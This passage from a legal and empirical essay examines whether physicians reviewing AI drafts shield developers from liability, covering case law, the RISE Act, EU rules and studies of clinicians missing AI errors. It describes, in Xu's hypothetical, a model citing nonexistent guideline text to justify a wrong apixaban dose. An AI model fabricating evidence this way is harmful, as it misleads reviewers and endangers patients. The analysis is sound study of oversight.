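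The patient's best authority is *Webb*. The California Supreme Court wrote that a supplier "cannot reasonably ignore known facts" that point to a substantial risk that the warning will fail, even when the buyer has its own duty to warn. Two-second approvals look like such facts. Marshall's reasons for protecting the chemical suppliers also mostly don't apply here. The developer can monitor the clinic's physicians continuously, and it has some control over how they work, because it could change the software so that they must open the latest kidney test before approving a renewal. In a partial dissent in *Webb*, Cantil-Sakauye suggested that information technology might let suppliers of raw materials identify and warn people exposed to their products.

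The other factors may also help the patient. A wrong dose can do serious harm, and the clinic group has a motive to tolerate fast approvals if it bought the software to save physicians' time. The logs could also weaken a superseding cause defence. Intuitive could say that it had not foreseen Bildsten's decision to ignore its advice, but the developer would find it hard to say the same about fast approvals that its own software recorded every day.

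The developer could reasonably answer that approval time does not measure judgment. A physician who approves most drafts in two seconds may be saving time for the few difficult ones, as in the earlier example of batch approval, or may have read the patient's record in another program before opening the draft. The logs would be much stronger evidence if they showed that physicians approved drafts in two seconds, without opening the test results, for the patients the developer had warned about.

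The developer could also point out that the supplier cases are mainly about warnings that never arrive. Webb did not know that the dust could cause cancer, but the clinic's physicians know about the kidney problem and fail to act on it. *Persons* suggests that a buyer's failure to act can matter too, but the buyer in that case was a rental shop, not a physician. If there is a warned physician in the chain, a court may apply the learned intermediary doctrine without reaching the question of reliance.

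The developer could also argue from Texas law. In *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*, Hecht (2004) considered the case of Raymond Gomez, who developed an incurable lung disease after working around abrasive blasting with flint. Employers in the industry had long known that the dust could kill, but many did little about it. A 1974 survey of about 400 businesses found their breathing equipment in a "generally deplorable" condition. Hecht nevertheless refused to base a duty on "some peculiar aspect of this one defendant's situation". Either all similar flint suppliers had to warn their customers' workers or none did. The court sent the case back because nothing showed that suppliers' warnings could generally reach those workers. On that approach, one developer's logs would not create a duty, but a court could impose one on all developers of such software if most of them keep similar logs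 and can act on them.

*Getting the Sand out of the Eyes of the Law* (Schwartz, Behrens and Crouse, 2006) argues that employers should bear the cost of their carelessness, because they have known of the risks for decades and are better placed to warn their workers. Behrens later represented business groups that supported Special Electric in *Webb*. The argument has some force for the clinic group, which set the caseload and can change it. Proposals for enterprise liability would also place more of the loss on organisations. But a court can hold the clinic group responsible without releasing the developer. The jury in *Webb* assigned fault to both the supplier and the buyer, with the larger share going to the buyer.

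A rule based on logs could also discourage developers from keeping them, since a company without logs could claim that it knew nothing. *Webb* limits that defence because courts judge a supplier by what a reasonable supplier would have known about its buyer. But a patient would find it harder to prove what a developer should have measured than what it did measure.

*Swayze* probably still protects the developer in most states when the clinic's physicians are the reviewers. The patient's argument is stronger against the developer of the system that drafts refusals of treatment for an insurer. The claims assistant who approves those drafts has no medical training, so the developer cannot easily claim that the assistant is a learned intermediary. If the assistant approves each draft in two seconds, the developer would have to explain why it still trusted the insurer's review. It would be in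 a better position if it had shown the insurer the approval times and obtained a promise to cut the caseload, much as Merck had the CDC agree by contract to provide warnings. But if the next month's logs still showed two-second approvals, the developer would have little reason to keep relying on that promise.

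## How the doctrine has been applied to AI

In two recent American cases about software that clinicians use to care for patients, the courts had to divide responsibility between the company behind the software and the professionals who acted on it. In the first, the company defeated a negligence claim but not a fraud claim. In the second, the court sent the negligence claims against the company to trial. Neither ruling rests on the learned intermediary doctrine, but in both cases a professional stood between the product and the patient.

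### A heart scan that nobody interpreted

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to find out who had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, who had licensed a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas, where employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal according to fixed protocols.

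The measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound were in the normal range, according to the report. One of the doctors, Saylor, reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went over it with Sampson. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of a congenital heart condition. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson's death and that he did not believe HeartWise had received them.

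In the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), Mendheim rejected the negligence claim that Sampson's widow, Alicia, had brought against HeartWise. The licence agreement left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and use accurate protocols, and Alicia Sampson had neither alleged nor shown that it failed to do either. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program meant for people in their fifties.

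This gives a developer much of the protection that the learned intermediary doctrine would, but on different legal grounds. The company is responsible for its own part of the work and the professional for the judgment. As in *Swayze*, the claim failed even though, according to Saylor, nobody had exercised that judgment on the images.

But the ruling is narrower than it looks. Mendheim pointed out that Alicia Sampson had never pleaded that HeartWise designed its program negligently, so the court did not decide that question. Her fraud claim against HeartWise also survived, because a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade her husband to choose the clinic. HeartWise had promised in its brochure that its assessment would eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", while its lawyers argued that diagnosis was the doctors' job. The court also revived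 the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss the claims.

### An order that started the next morning

In April 2016 a Virginia surgeon, Alexandria Booth, removed 25-year-old Michael Taylor's gallbladder. He had sleep apnea, so she wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously overnight. She entered the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m., choosing "daily" and "once" from the menus. She did not know that "once" set the start time to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m.

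The real start time appeared only on a second screen, at the bottom of a list of all 30 of Booth's orders. She would have had to scroll down to see it, but the software let her approve the whole list at once, and she did. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. Brain damage has left him unable to walk or bathe without help.

Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, but the Fourth Circuit sent the case to trial in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), with Keenan writing for two of the three judges. A jury could find two faults in the design: the order screen showed a start time that was no longer true, and the list let a physician approve orders without looking at them. A jury could also find that Cerner should have warned physicians about the hidden default. In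 2009 a physician at another hospital had complained that the software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day, and Cerner had responded by displaying the start time in a brighter colour at that hospital.

Booth's mistake did not automatically protect Cerner. Under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and someone else's negligence relieves the manufacturer of liability only if the manufacturer did not contribute to the injury "in the slightest degree".

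Wilkinson dissented, writing that hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap, had ignored an anaesthesiologist's separate order for the same monitoring, and had skipped a check of Taylor's vital signs. He feared that lawsuits like this one would deter companies from making products that improve patient care. Boranian (2022), writing for defence lawyers, likewise points out that the confirmation displayed the right time. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. It also left Cerner free to argue at trial that the hospital was a sophisticated user.

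In a footnote in the opinion, Keenan found too little evidence for a failure-to-warn claim based only on the approval list, but kept the list as part of the design claim. The distinction makes sense because Virginia requires no warning about an obvious danger, and a physician who signs 30 orders after reading the first few presumably knows that she has not read the rest. It may still be unreasonable to sell software that makes it so easy to sign unread orders. The same could be true of the button that lets the clinic's physician approve 40 draft renewals at once.

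### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

The learned intermediary doctrine governs warnings and does not make a dangerous design acceptable. Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, quotes the general test from the Restatement (Third), under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The official commentary adds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A safer design still works when people overlook a warning or forget it because they are busy.

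The developer of the renewals software could write "check kidney function before approving" in its manual, or it could make the software hold back a draft until the physician has opened the latest kidney test. If the second option is inexpensive and prevents many more injuries, a patient can argue that the developer should have chosen it, even if the manual was clear.

Drugs are a partial exception because a manufacturer usually can't remove a side effect without creating a different drug. Under the Restatement, a prescription drug's design is therefore defective only if informed providers would not prescribe the drug to any class of patients. The developer of an approval screen can change it in the next update, so this reason for leniency mostly doesn't apply.

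Sundholm doubts that design claims will help patients much when an AI system is opaque and keeps learning. If nobody can foresee how the system will go wrong, a patient will struggle to prove that a safer design would have been worth its cost. Warning claims have the same problem because they too cover only foreseeable risks. The problem is serious when the fault is inside the model, but smaller when it is in the review screen. The experts in *Lowe* compared Cerner's screens with published usability standards, and an expert could do the same for a batch-approval button without understanding the AI model's calculations.

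A patient who relies on strict product liability must also persuade the court that software is a product. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most American decisions suggest computerized information is not a product, but it cites *Lowe* as a sign that the debate is far from over. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) reports that defence lawyers are still discussing whether software is a product and how the learned intermediary doctrine applies to software that changes after the sale.

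### The RISE Act

Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. On June 12, 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client.

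In return, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, performance, intended use and limitations. It must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt, which the model receives before any user's question, and any guiding document from its training. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

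It must also give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use". This requirement comes closest to an adequate warning. At the invented clinic, the developer would have to tell physicians about the system's errors with kidney patients if it knew of them. A developer that had never sorted its test results by kidney function would have no such known limitation to report. The model card offers some protection against this lack of testing, but only if the developer's competitors test their own products well.

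The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation survive. The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it discovers the kidney problem on March 1, the deadline is March 31, and a patient whom the error injures on March 20 has no claim unless one of those exceptions applies. After the deadline, a patient can sue only if the missing update caused the injury. This is the same warnings-causation requirement that defeated Victor Motus's claim, and a patient whose physician never reads such documents could lose for the same reason.

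The immunity is also much broader than the learned intermediary doctrine. The doctrine is a defense only to failure-to-warn claims, whereas the bill protects developers from civil liability for errors under any legal theory, so it would probably bar many design claims too. Its definition of "error" includes false outputs whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee.

All of this protection depends on who used the product. The bill defines a learned professional as someone who has specialised training, holds a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools", including AI. The first three requirements concern a person's status, and a court could check them from records. The fourth concerns behaviour, and it is in doubt when a physician approves 120 drafts an hour.

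A court could read that requirement in two ways. It might presume that licensed physicians exercise judgment, as Owens did in *Dearinger*. The developer would then keep its immunity even if the physician approved every draft without reading it. Or the court might ask what the physician did with the draft at issue. A patient could then defeat the immunity by proving that the physician never opened the draft, which would give developers a strong reason to care about how physicians use their software. The bill's text does not settle which reading applies, so it is unclear whether the bill protects developers when physician review is only nominal.

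The bill would not help the developer whose system drafts an insurer's refusals of treatment, because the claims assistant who approves them is not a licensed professional. Even if a physician approved them instead, the patients would probably not be the physician's clients, since a client must engage the professional and rely on their advice.

A rival bill, the AI LEAD Act, would expand developers' liability by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025.

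### Can a physician be an intermediary for AI?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine suits AI. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that it depends on whether the AI advises a clinician or the patient. If it advises a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record, the clinician can exercise independent judgment before any advice reaches the patient, and the doctrine may protect the developer. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no intermediary and so no basis for that protection.

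Many people already get health advice directly from AI. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey in which 21.5% of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. Courts have not decided what developers owe such users. In May 2025 a federal judge held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can be a product in a design claim, but the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal.

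A pilot scheme in Utah fits neither situation well. It allows a platform called Doctronic to use AI to authorise prescription renewals for certain non-controlled drugs, which is close to the invented clinic without its physician. Etkin and Joralemon leave the scheme aside because it raises separate questions about medical licensing, but it exposes a weakness in any rule that depends only on a clinician's presence. A physician who approves 40 drafts unread sends out the same prescriptions as a system that needs no approval, yet under such a rule the developer would have a defence only when the physician was there.

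In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) is more sceptical of the doctrine, even when a physician is involved. Tschider argues that courts will deny patients just compensation if the courts trust the FDA's review of AI devices and physicians' expertise too much. Etkin and Joralemon cite the article to support the doubt that a physician can be a meaningful intermediary for a "black box", a system whose reasoning she cannot see.

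The doctrine presumes that physicians are better placed than manufacturers to judge what a product will do to a particular patient. But Xu (2026) argues in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that when a large language model invents a convincing justification for its advice, a busy physician is worse placed than the developer to detect the failure.

In Xu's illustrative case, an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, a sign of impaired kidney function. Under the label for the blood thinner apixaban, patients should get a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day if they meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 or higher. This patient meets all three. The AI model extracts every figure correctly but recommends 5 mg, citing guideline language that does not exist. The physician approves the dose under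 time pressure, and the patient bleeds severely.

The case shows how fluent text can mislead a reviewer, but it doesn't show that opacity makes review impossible. The physician could have caught the error by comparing three numbers with the drug's label, without knowing how the model worked. Effective review depends on being able to check the output against something else. A dose is often easy to check, but a model's estimate that a patient has an 8% chance of developing sepsis is much harder, because the physician may have nothing to compare it with. Tschider's doubt is therefore much stronger for AI systems whose outputs are hard to check.

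Xu proposes that a developer's liability should rise as its system operates with less meaningful human review, whatever the system's official classification. When a clinician must approve each output, the developer would share liability if the system fabricated its evidence and the clinician could not realistically have checked it. The developer of a system that works without meaningful review would face strict liability. In one of Xu's scenarios, a clinic's chatbot rates a patient's suicide risk as low, and the patient dies by suicide. Clinicians are nominally responsible for the chatbot's ratings, but the clinic assigns a review only when a rating exceeds a threshold, and clinicians have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" ratings over the past year. Xu would consider moving this system into the strictest liability category.

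Unlike *Swayze*, this would give courts a reason to look at how review works in practice. But an acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself. If a system is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of its outputs. The clinic in Xu's scenario does not send the low-risk ratings for review at all, which is more telling. Xu describes the whole framework as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

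### The case for keeping the doctrine

Defence lawyers see less reason for change. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), which is about drug manufacturers rather than AI developers, argues that manufacturers should continue to rely on the doctrine when AI helps physicians choose a drug. The doctrine assumes that physicians know more about medicines than patients do, and a physician with a good AI system presumably knows more still. If the physician and the AI make the same recommendation, the firm thinks the case for the doctrine is stronger. The firm even asks whether AI that replaces a physician should count as a learned intermediary.

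A physician's agreement with the system is reassuring only if the physician reached it independently. At the invented clinic, physicians deciding alone would get 100 of 1,000 renewals wrong, and the system would get 50 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about roughly five patients, so a renewal they both recommend is very likely to be right. If the physician approves every draft, they agree about all 1,000 patients, including the 50 with wrong renewals, and the agreement adds no evidence that a draft is right. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence, not just a human presence.

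The firm's argument works better for drug manufacturers than it would for AI developers. A drug manufacturer did not cause the AI's mistake and may know nothing about the system a hospital has bought. It has still warned the medical profession about its drug, and it would be odd if it lost its defence because the hospital bought software. An AI developer that invokes the doctrine is asking for protection from the consequences of its own product's advice.

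### Sharing the loss

Sundholm would hold clinicians, health systems and developers jointly liable, which would avoid much of the argument over who was at fault. They share an aim when they use an AI system to treat patients, so an injured patient could recover from any of them. The court would then divide the cost among them in proportion to their responsibility.

Sundholm imagines an eye-screening tool that detects disease 90% of the time, compared with 70% for competent clinicians. After its fifth update, the tool misses a case of disease that its earlier versions would have caught but a competent clinician would have missed. A malpractice claim would probably fail, because no clinician did worse than a competent colleague would have. Sundholm would still have the patient compensated, because the tool did worse than its earlier versions.

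The main advantage for the clinic's patients is that they would not have to prove whether a careful physician would have caught the error. The group would also have a reason to lower the caseload, and the developer would have a reason to improve the review screen, although each would bear only part of the cost of changing nothing.

The tool's own standard is hard to define. Sundholm suggests using its average performance, but an update could improve the average while making the tool worse for kidney patients. Sundholm leans towards liability when a new version misses a case that an older one would have caught, even if its average is no worse. Developers could then face claims over an update that helped patients overall.

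### What would a shield reward?

According to the RISE Act's findings, uncertainty about liability is holding back the responsible use of AI, and professionals need clear information about the tools they use. The bill therefore offers developers fewer lawsuits in exchange for more disclosure. With the disclosures, a clinic group could compare competing products before buying one, and a physician could learn which patients need a closer look.

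But a developer can also meet the bill's other main condition, use by a professional, without doing much for patients. A product that advises patients directly gets no immunity. The same product may qualify if the developer has a licensed physician approve its advice. The phrase about independent judgment is the only part of the bill that might require the physician to have enough time or the right test results.

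A developer can already benefit from adding a human reviewer. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, describes QuantX, a system that analyses breast images for signs of cancer. Because radiologists must validate its diagnoses, the FDA considered it less risky and reviewed it less thoroughly. That may well have been sensible, since a radiologist can look at the same image. In *Sampson*, a sentence about final decision-making authority in the licence agreement helped to protect HeartWise, although nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the job of ensuring that medical AI works falls to the individual provider in the room.

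The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

The label doesn't fit every reviewer who gets blamed. A physician who has 30 seconds and no kidney test on the screen has little control over whether the error gets through, but one who has the test result and plenty of time, and still approves the draft unread, has failed to do the job. Booth was in between, because she signed a list she had not read but a screen had shown her the wrong start time. Keenan's approach allows a jury to hold the software company liable in such a case without finding the surgeon blameless.

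Physicians at the clinic would spend five times as long on review if they gave each draft two and a half minutes instead of 30 seconds. If the developer is immune either way, it has no legal reason to prefer the slower review, and software that promises faster review is easier to sell. The threat of malpractice claims gives the clinic group some reason to slow down, but that threat did not change the surgeons' routine in *Swayze*.

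Liability could also harm patients. If fear of lawsuits kept the clinic's system off the market, the clinic's physicians would make twice as many errors as the system does. Wilkinson's warning about deterring useful products therefore deserves weight, though neither he nor the bill's findings gave figures on how often liability has kept clinical software from patients.

Stricter conditions for protection could keep some of the benefits of both approaches. Xu would offer developers a safe harbour only if they disclosed their systems' limits, built in safeguards, kept auditable records and complied with regulation. The developer of the renewals software could then earn protection by recording whether physicians open the relevant test results. A legislature could go further and withdraw the protection if the records showed that physicians hardly ever opened the results.

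### The European approach

A developer has much less to gain from adding a reviewer under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). As Xu notes, the directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and European law has no exact equivalent of the learned intermediary doctrine. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it matters more now that the European Commission has listed its separate proposal on AI liability for withdrawal.

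An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive makes defect and causation easier to prove in some technically complex cases. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take labels and instructions into account, but according to the directive's introductory text, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party's mistake contributed to the harm.

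Suppose the clinic group operated in Germany and its system drafted a dangerous dose for a kidney patient. If the system was defective, the developer would be liable to the patient even if it had warned the physician and the physician had approved the draft without reading it. The developer might then try to recover part of the compensation from the physician or the clinic group under national law.

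The physician's review could still affect whether the system was defective. One wrong draft in 20 might be tolerable in a system whose users check every draft, but not in one that sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy. The directive requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. If a developer defended its error rate by pointing to the physician's review, courts would therefore have reason to look at how carefully physicians actually check such software's drafts.

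## How often expert reviewers catch AI errors

Courts that presume a licensed professional exercises independent judgment are making a factual assumption that researchers can test. The most direct test is to show professionals AI outputs that the researchers know are wrong and measure the share they correct, called the detection rate. In several experiments with clinicians, the detection rate has been between a fifth and a half. Yet in some large trials, professionals working with AI have clearly outperformed those working without it. These results are compatible because AI can improve a professional's work overall even if the professional catches few of its mistakes.

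### Acting on an error and missing one

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which a reviewer acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem the software didn't flag. At the invented clinic group, a physician who approves a draft renewal with too high a dose makes an error of commission. If the software also marks dangerous drug combinations, a physician who checks for them only when a mark appears will eventually make an error of omission.

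Researchers first described the problem in aviation. Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes, argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". Workload may encourage this, since checking takes time that many clinicians do not have. Trust earned by past accuracy may also contribute. The law professor Nicholson Price, in an interview with Michigan Law, observes that people tend to defer to a machine that has given them good answers for a while. This is often sensible, since a physician who has seen 95 good drafts out of 100 has a reason to expect the next one to be good too.

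Reviewers may also miss more errors when they read the AI's answer first, because they then never form an independent view. The evidence for this cause is thinner. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. Disagreeing can also take more work and carry more risk than agreeing. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The specialist is formally free to override the tool, but would then have to document the decision, reassure the patient and accept the risk of liability if the tool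 turns out to be right.

Reviewers may miss some AI errors for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong advice from language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied how physicians respond to good and bad advice from a language model in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, at first alone. They then saw the model's answer and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and judged whether each source supported that answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

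Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions the system got right from those it got wrong:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing the advice | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right after seeing the advice | 577 | 31 |

The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the system was wrong, a detection rate of about 34%. Without its advice, they had been right in 48 of those 92. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the system was right, usually because they kept their own first answer. In total, the physicians alone made 215 errors, the physicians with the system made 128, and the system alone would have made 92. The system helped the physicians a great deal, but their review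 added more errors than it corrected, so by that measure they were not real checks.

The physicians did consider the citations when deciding whether to accept the system's advice. In cases where a physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, physicians who saw no citation supporting the system kept their own answer 23 of 25 times. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own answer only 8 of 23 times. Relying on the citations was reasonable, since the system was right far more often when a source seemed to support it, but this strategy failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

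These were exam-style questions without patients, and the system ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was weaker than the best models of its time. But the procedure probably favoured careful review, because every physician had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and then inspect the sources. The physician with 30 seconds per draft could hardly do that.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

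Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error, so the gap on the other half was probably about twice as large. Physicians in the flawed group also chose the correct diagnosis as their preferred one less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

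All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. That is far more instruction than any warning label could provide, but wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect how much good recommendations helped the other physicians, in addition to the harm from bad ones.

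*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. So a reviewer who sees a wrong output may do worse than one who sees no AI output. Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were less accurate when the AI's recommendations were systematically biased, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

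### Does expertise protect the reviewer?

The learned intermediary doctrine rests on the expert's knowledge, so it matters whether experts resist bad advice better than beginners. The best-known test is from 2023, before most clinicians had used a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

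| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were bad. The veterans were then right more than twice as often as the beginners, though they still gave the wrong rating more often than not. With good suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen no reason to prefer the veterans.

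The figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. No patient depended on the result. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions.

Other specialties show a similar pattern. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports that AI assistance could lead pathologists to make clinically important errors and that the youngest were the most vulnerable. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggested diagnoses significantly helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. Less experienced physicians therefore seem to have the most to gain from AI and to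 be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

This gives some support to the courts' insistence on a qualified intermediary. A nurse like Edith Frederick, who had never learned to weigh a vaccine's risks, would presumably catch fewer errors than a specialist. The same evidence gives much less support to presuming that anyone with the right licence checks effectively, since Dratsch's least experienced group were also radiologists.

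### Missing what the machine missed

When a system fails to flag something, the reviewer has nothing specific to disagree with. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

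Similarly, in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers of the ultrasound images agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality, and caught the error in the other 30%.

Omissions matter particularly for advice from language models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 24 prominent AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions that physicians had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the systems' potentially severe errors were omissions of something important, such as a necessary test, rather than dangerous recommendations. Wu and colleagues write that an incomplete answer looks identical to a comprehensive one. A physician can check a recommended dose against the drug's label, but to spot a missing test they have to work out which tests the patient needs.

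### Trials in which radiologists did well with AI

The best evidence in favour of human review with AI comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

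Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a clear result. The most important measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI group was not substantially worse off. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

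MASAI is in several respects stronger evidence than any of the experiments with wrong advice. It was much larger, it took place in a real screening programme, and the researchers followed the women long enough to find cancers that everyone had missed. If automation bias were as severe and AI errors as common in practice as they were in Dratsch's experiment, the AI group should have done worse.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without AI, also found little harm. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting the wrong prediction caused harm in only 12 of those, under the study's strict definition. This suggests that a wrong prediction seldom led pathologists away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have made. They did not necessarily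 correct the other 108 errors, though, because they may have got some of those cases wrong with or without AI.

Reviewers can also be quite reliable when they disagree with an AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions when at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI about a fracture, and the radiologists were right on 76 of them. The count leaves out the AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show whether they objected often enough.

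In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist then reviewed the result. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI, rather than a radiologist, had made the error. Automation bias would predict the opposite. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% vs. 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

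### What a good team result shows

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. The share of cancers found depends on the AI's sorting, its marks and the radiologists' judgment together, so it does not show whether radiologists catch most of the AI's errors or how often the AI corrects theirs.

An invented example shows how a team can improve while its human members become worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 80 of the cancers and misses 20. Radiologists working alone would find 71% of each kind, or 57 of the marked cancers and 14 of the unmarked ones, for a total of 71. With the AI's help, they find 72 of the marked cancers but only 8 of the unmarked ones (40%, close to the 39% in the eye-tracking study). The total rises to 80, so more women receive timely treatment, but the radiologists miss six cancers that they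 would have found without the AI.

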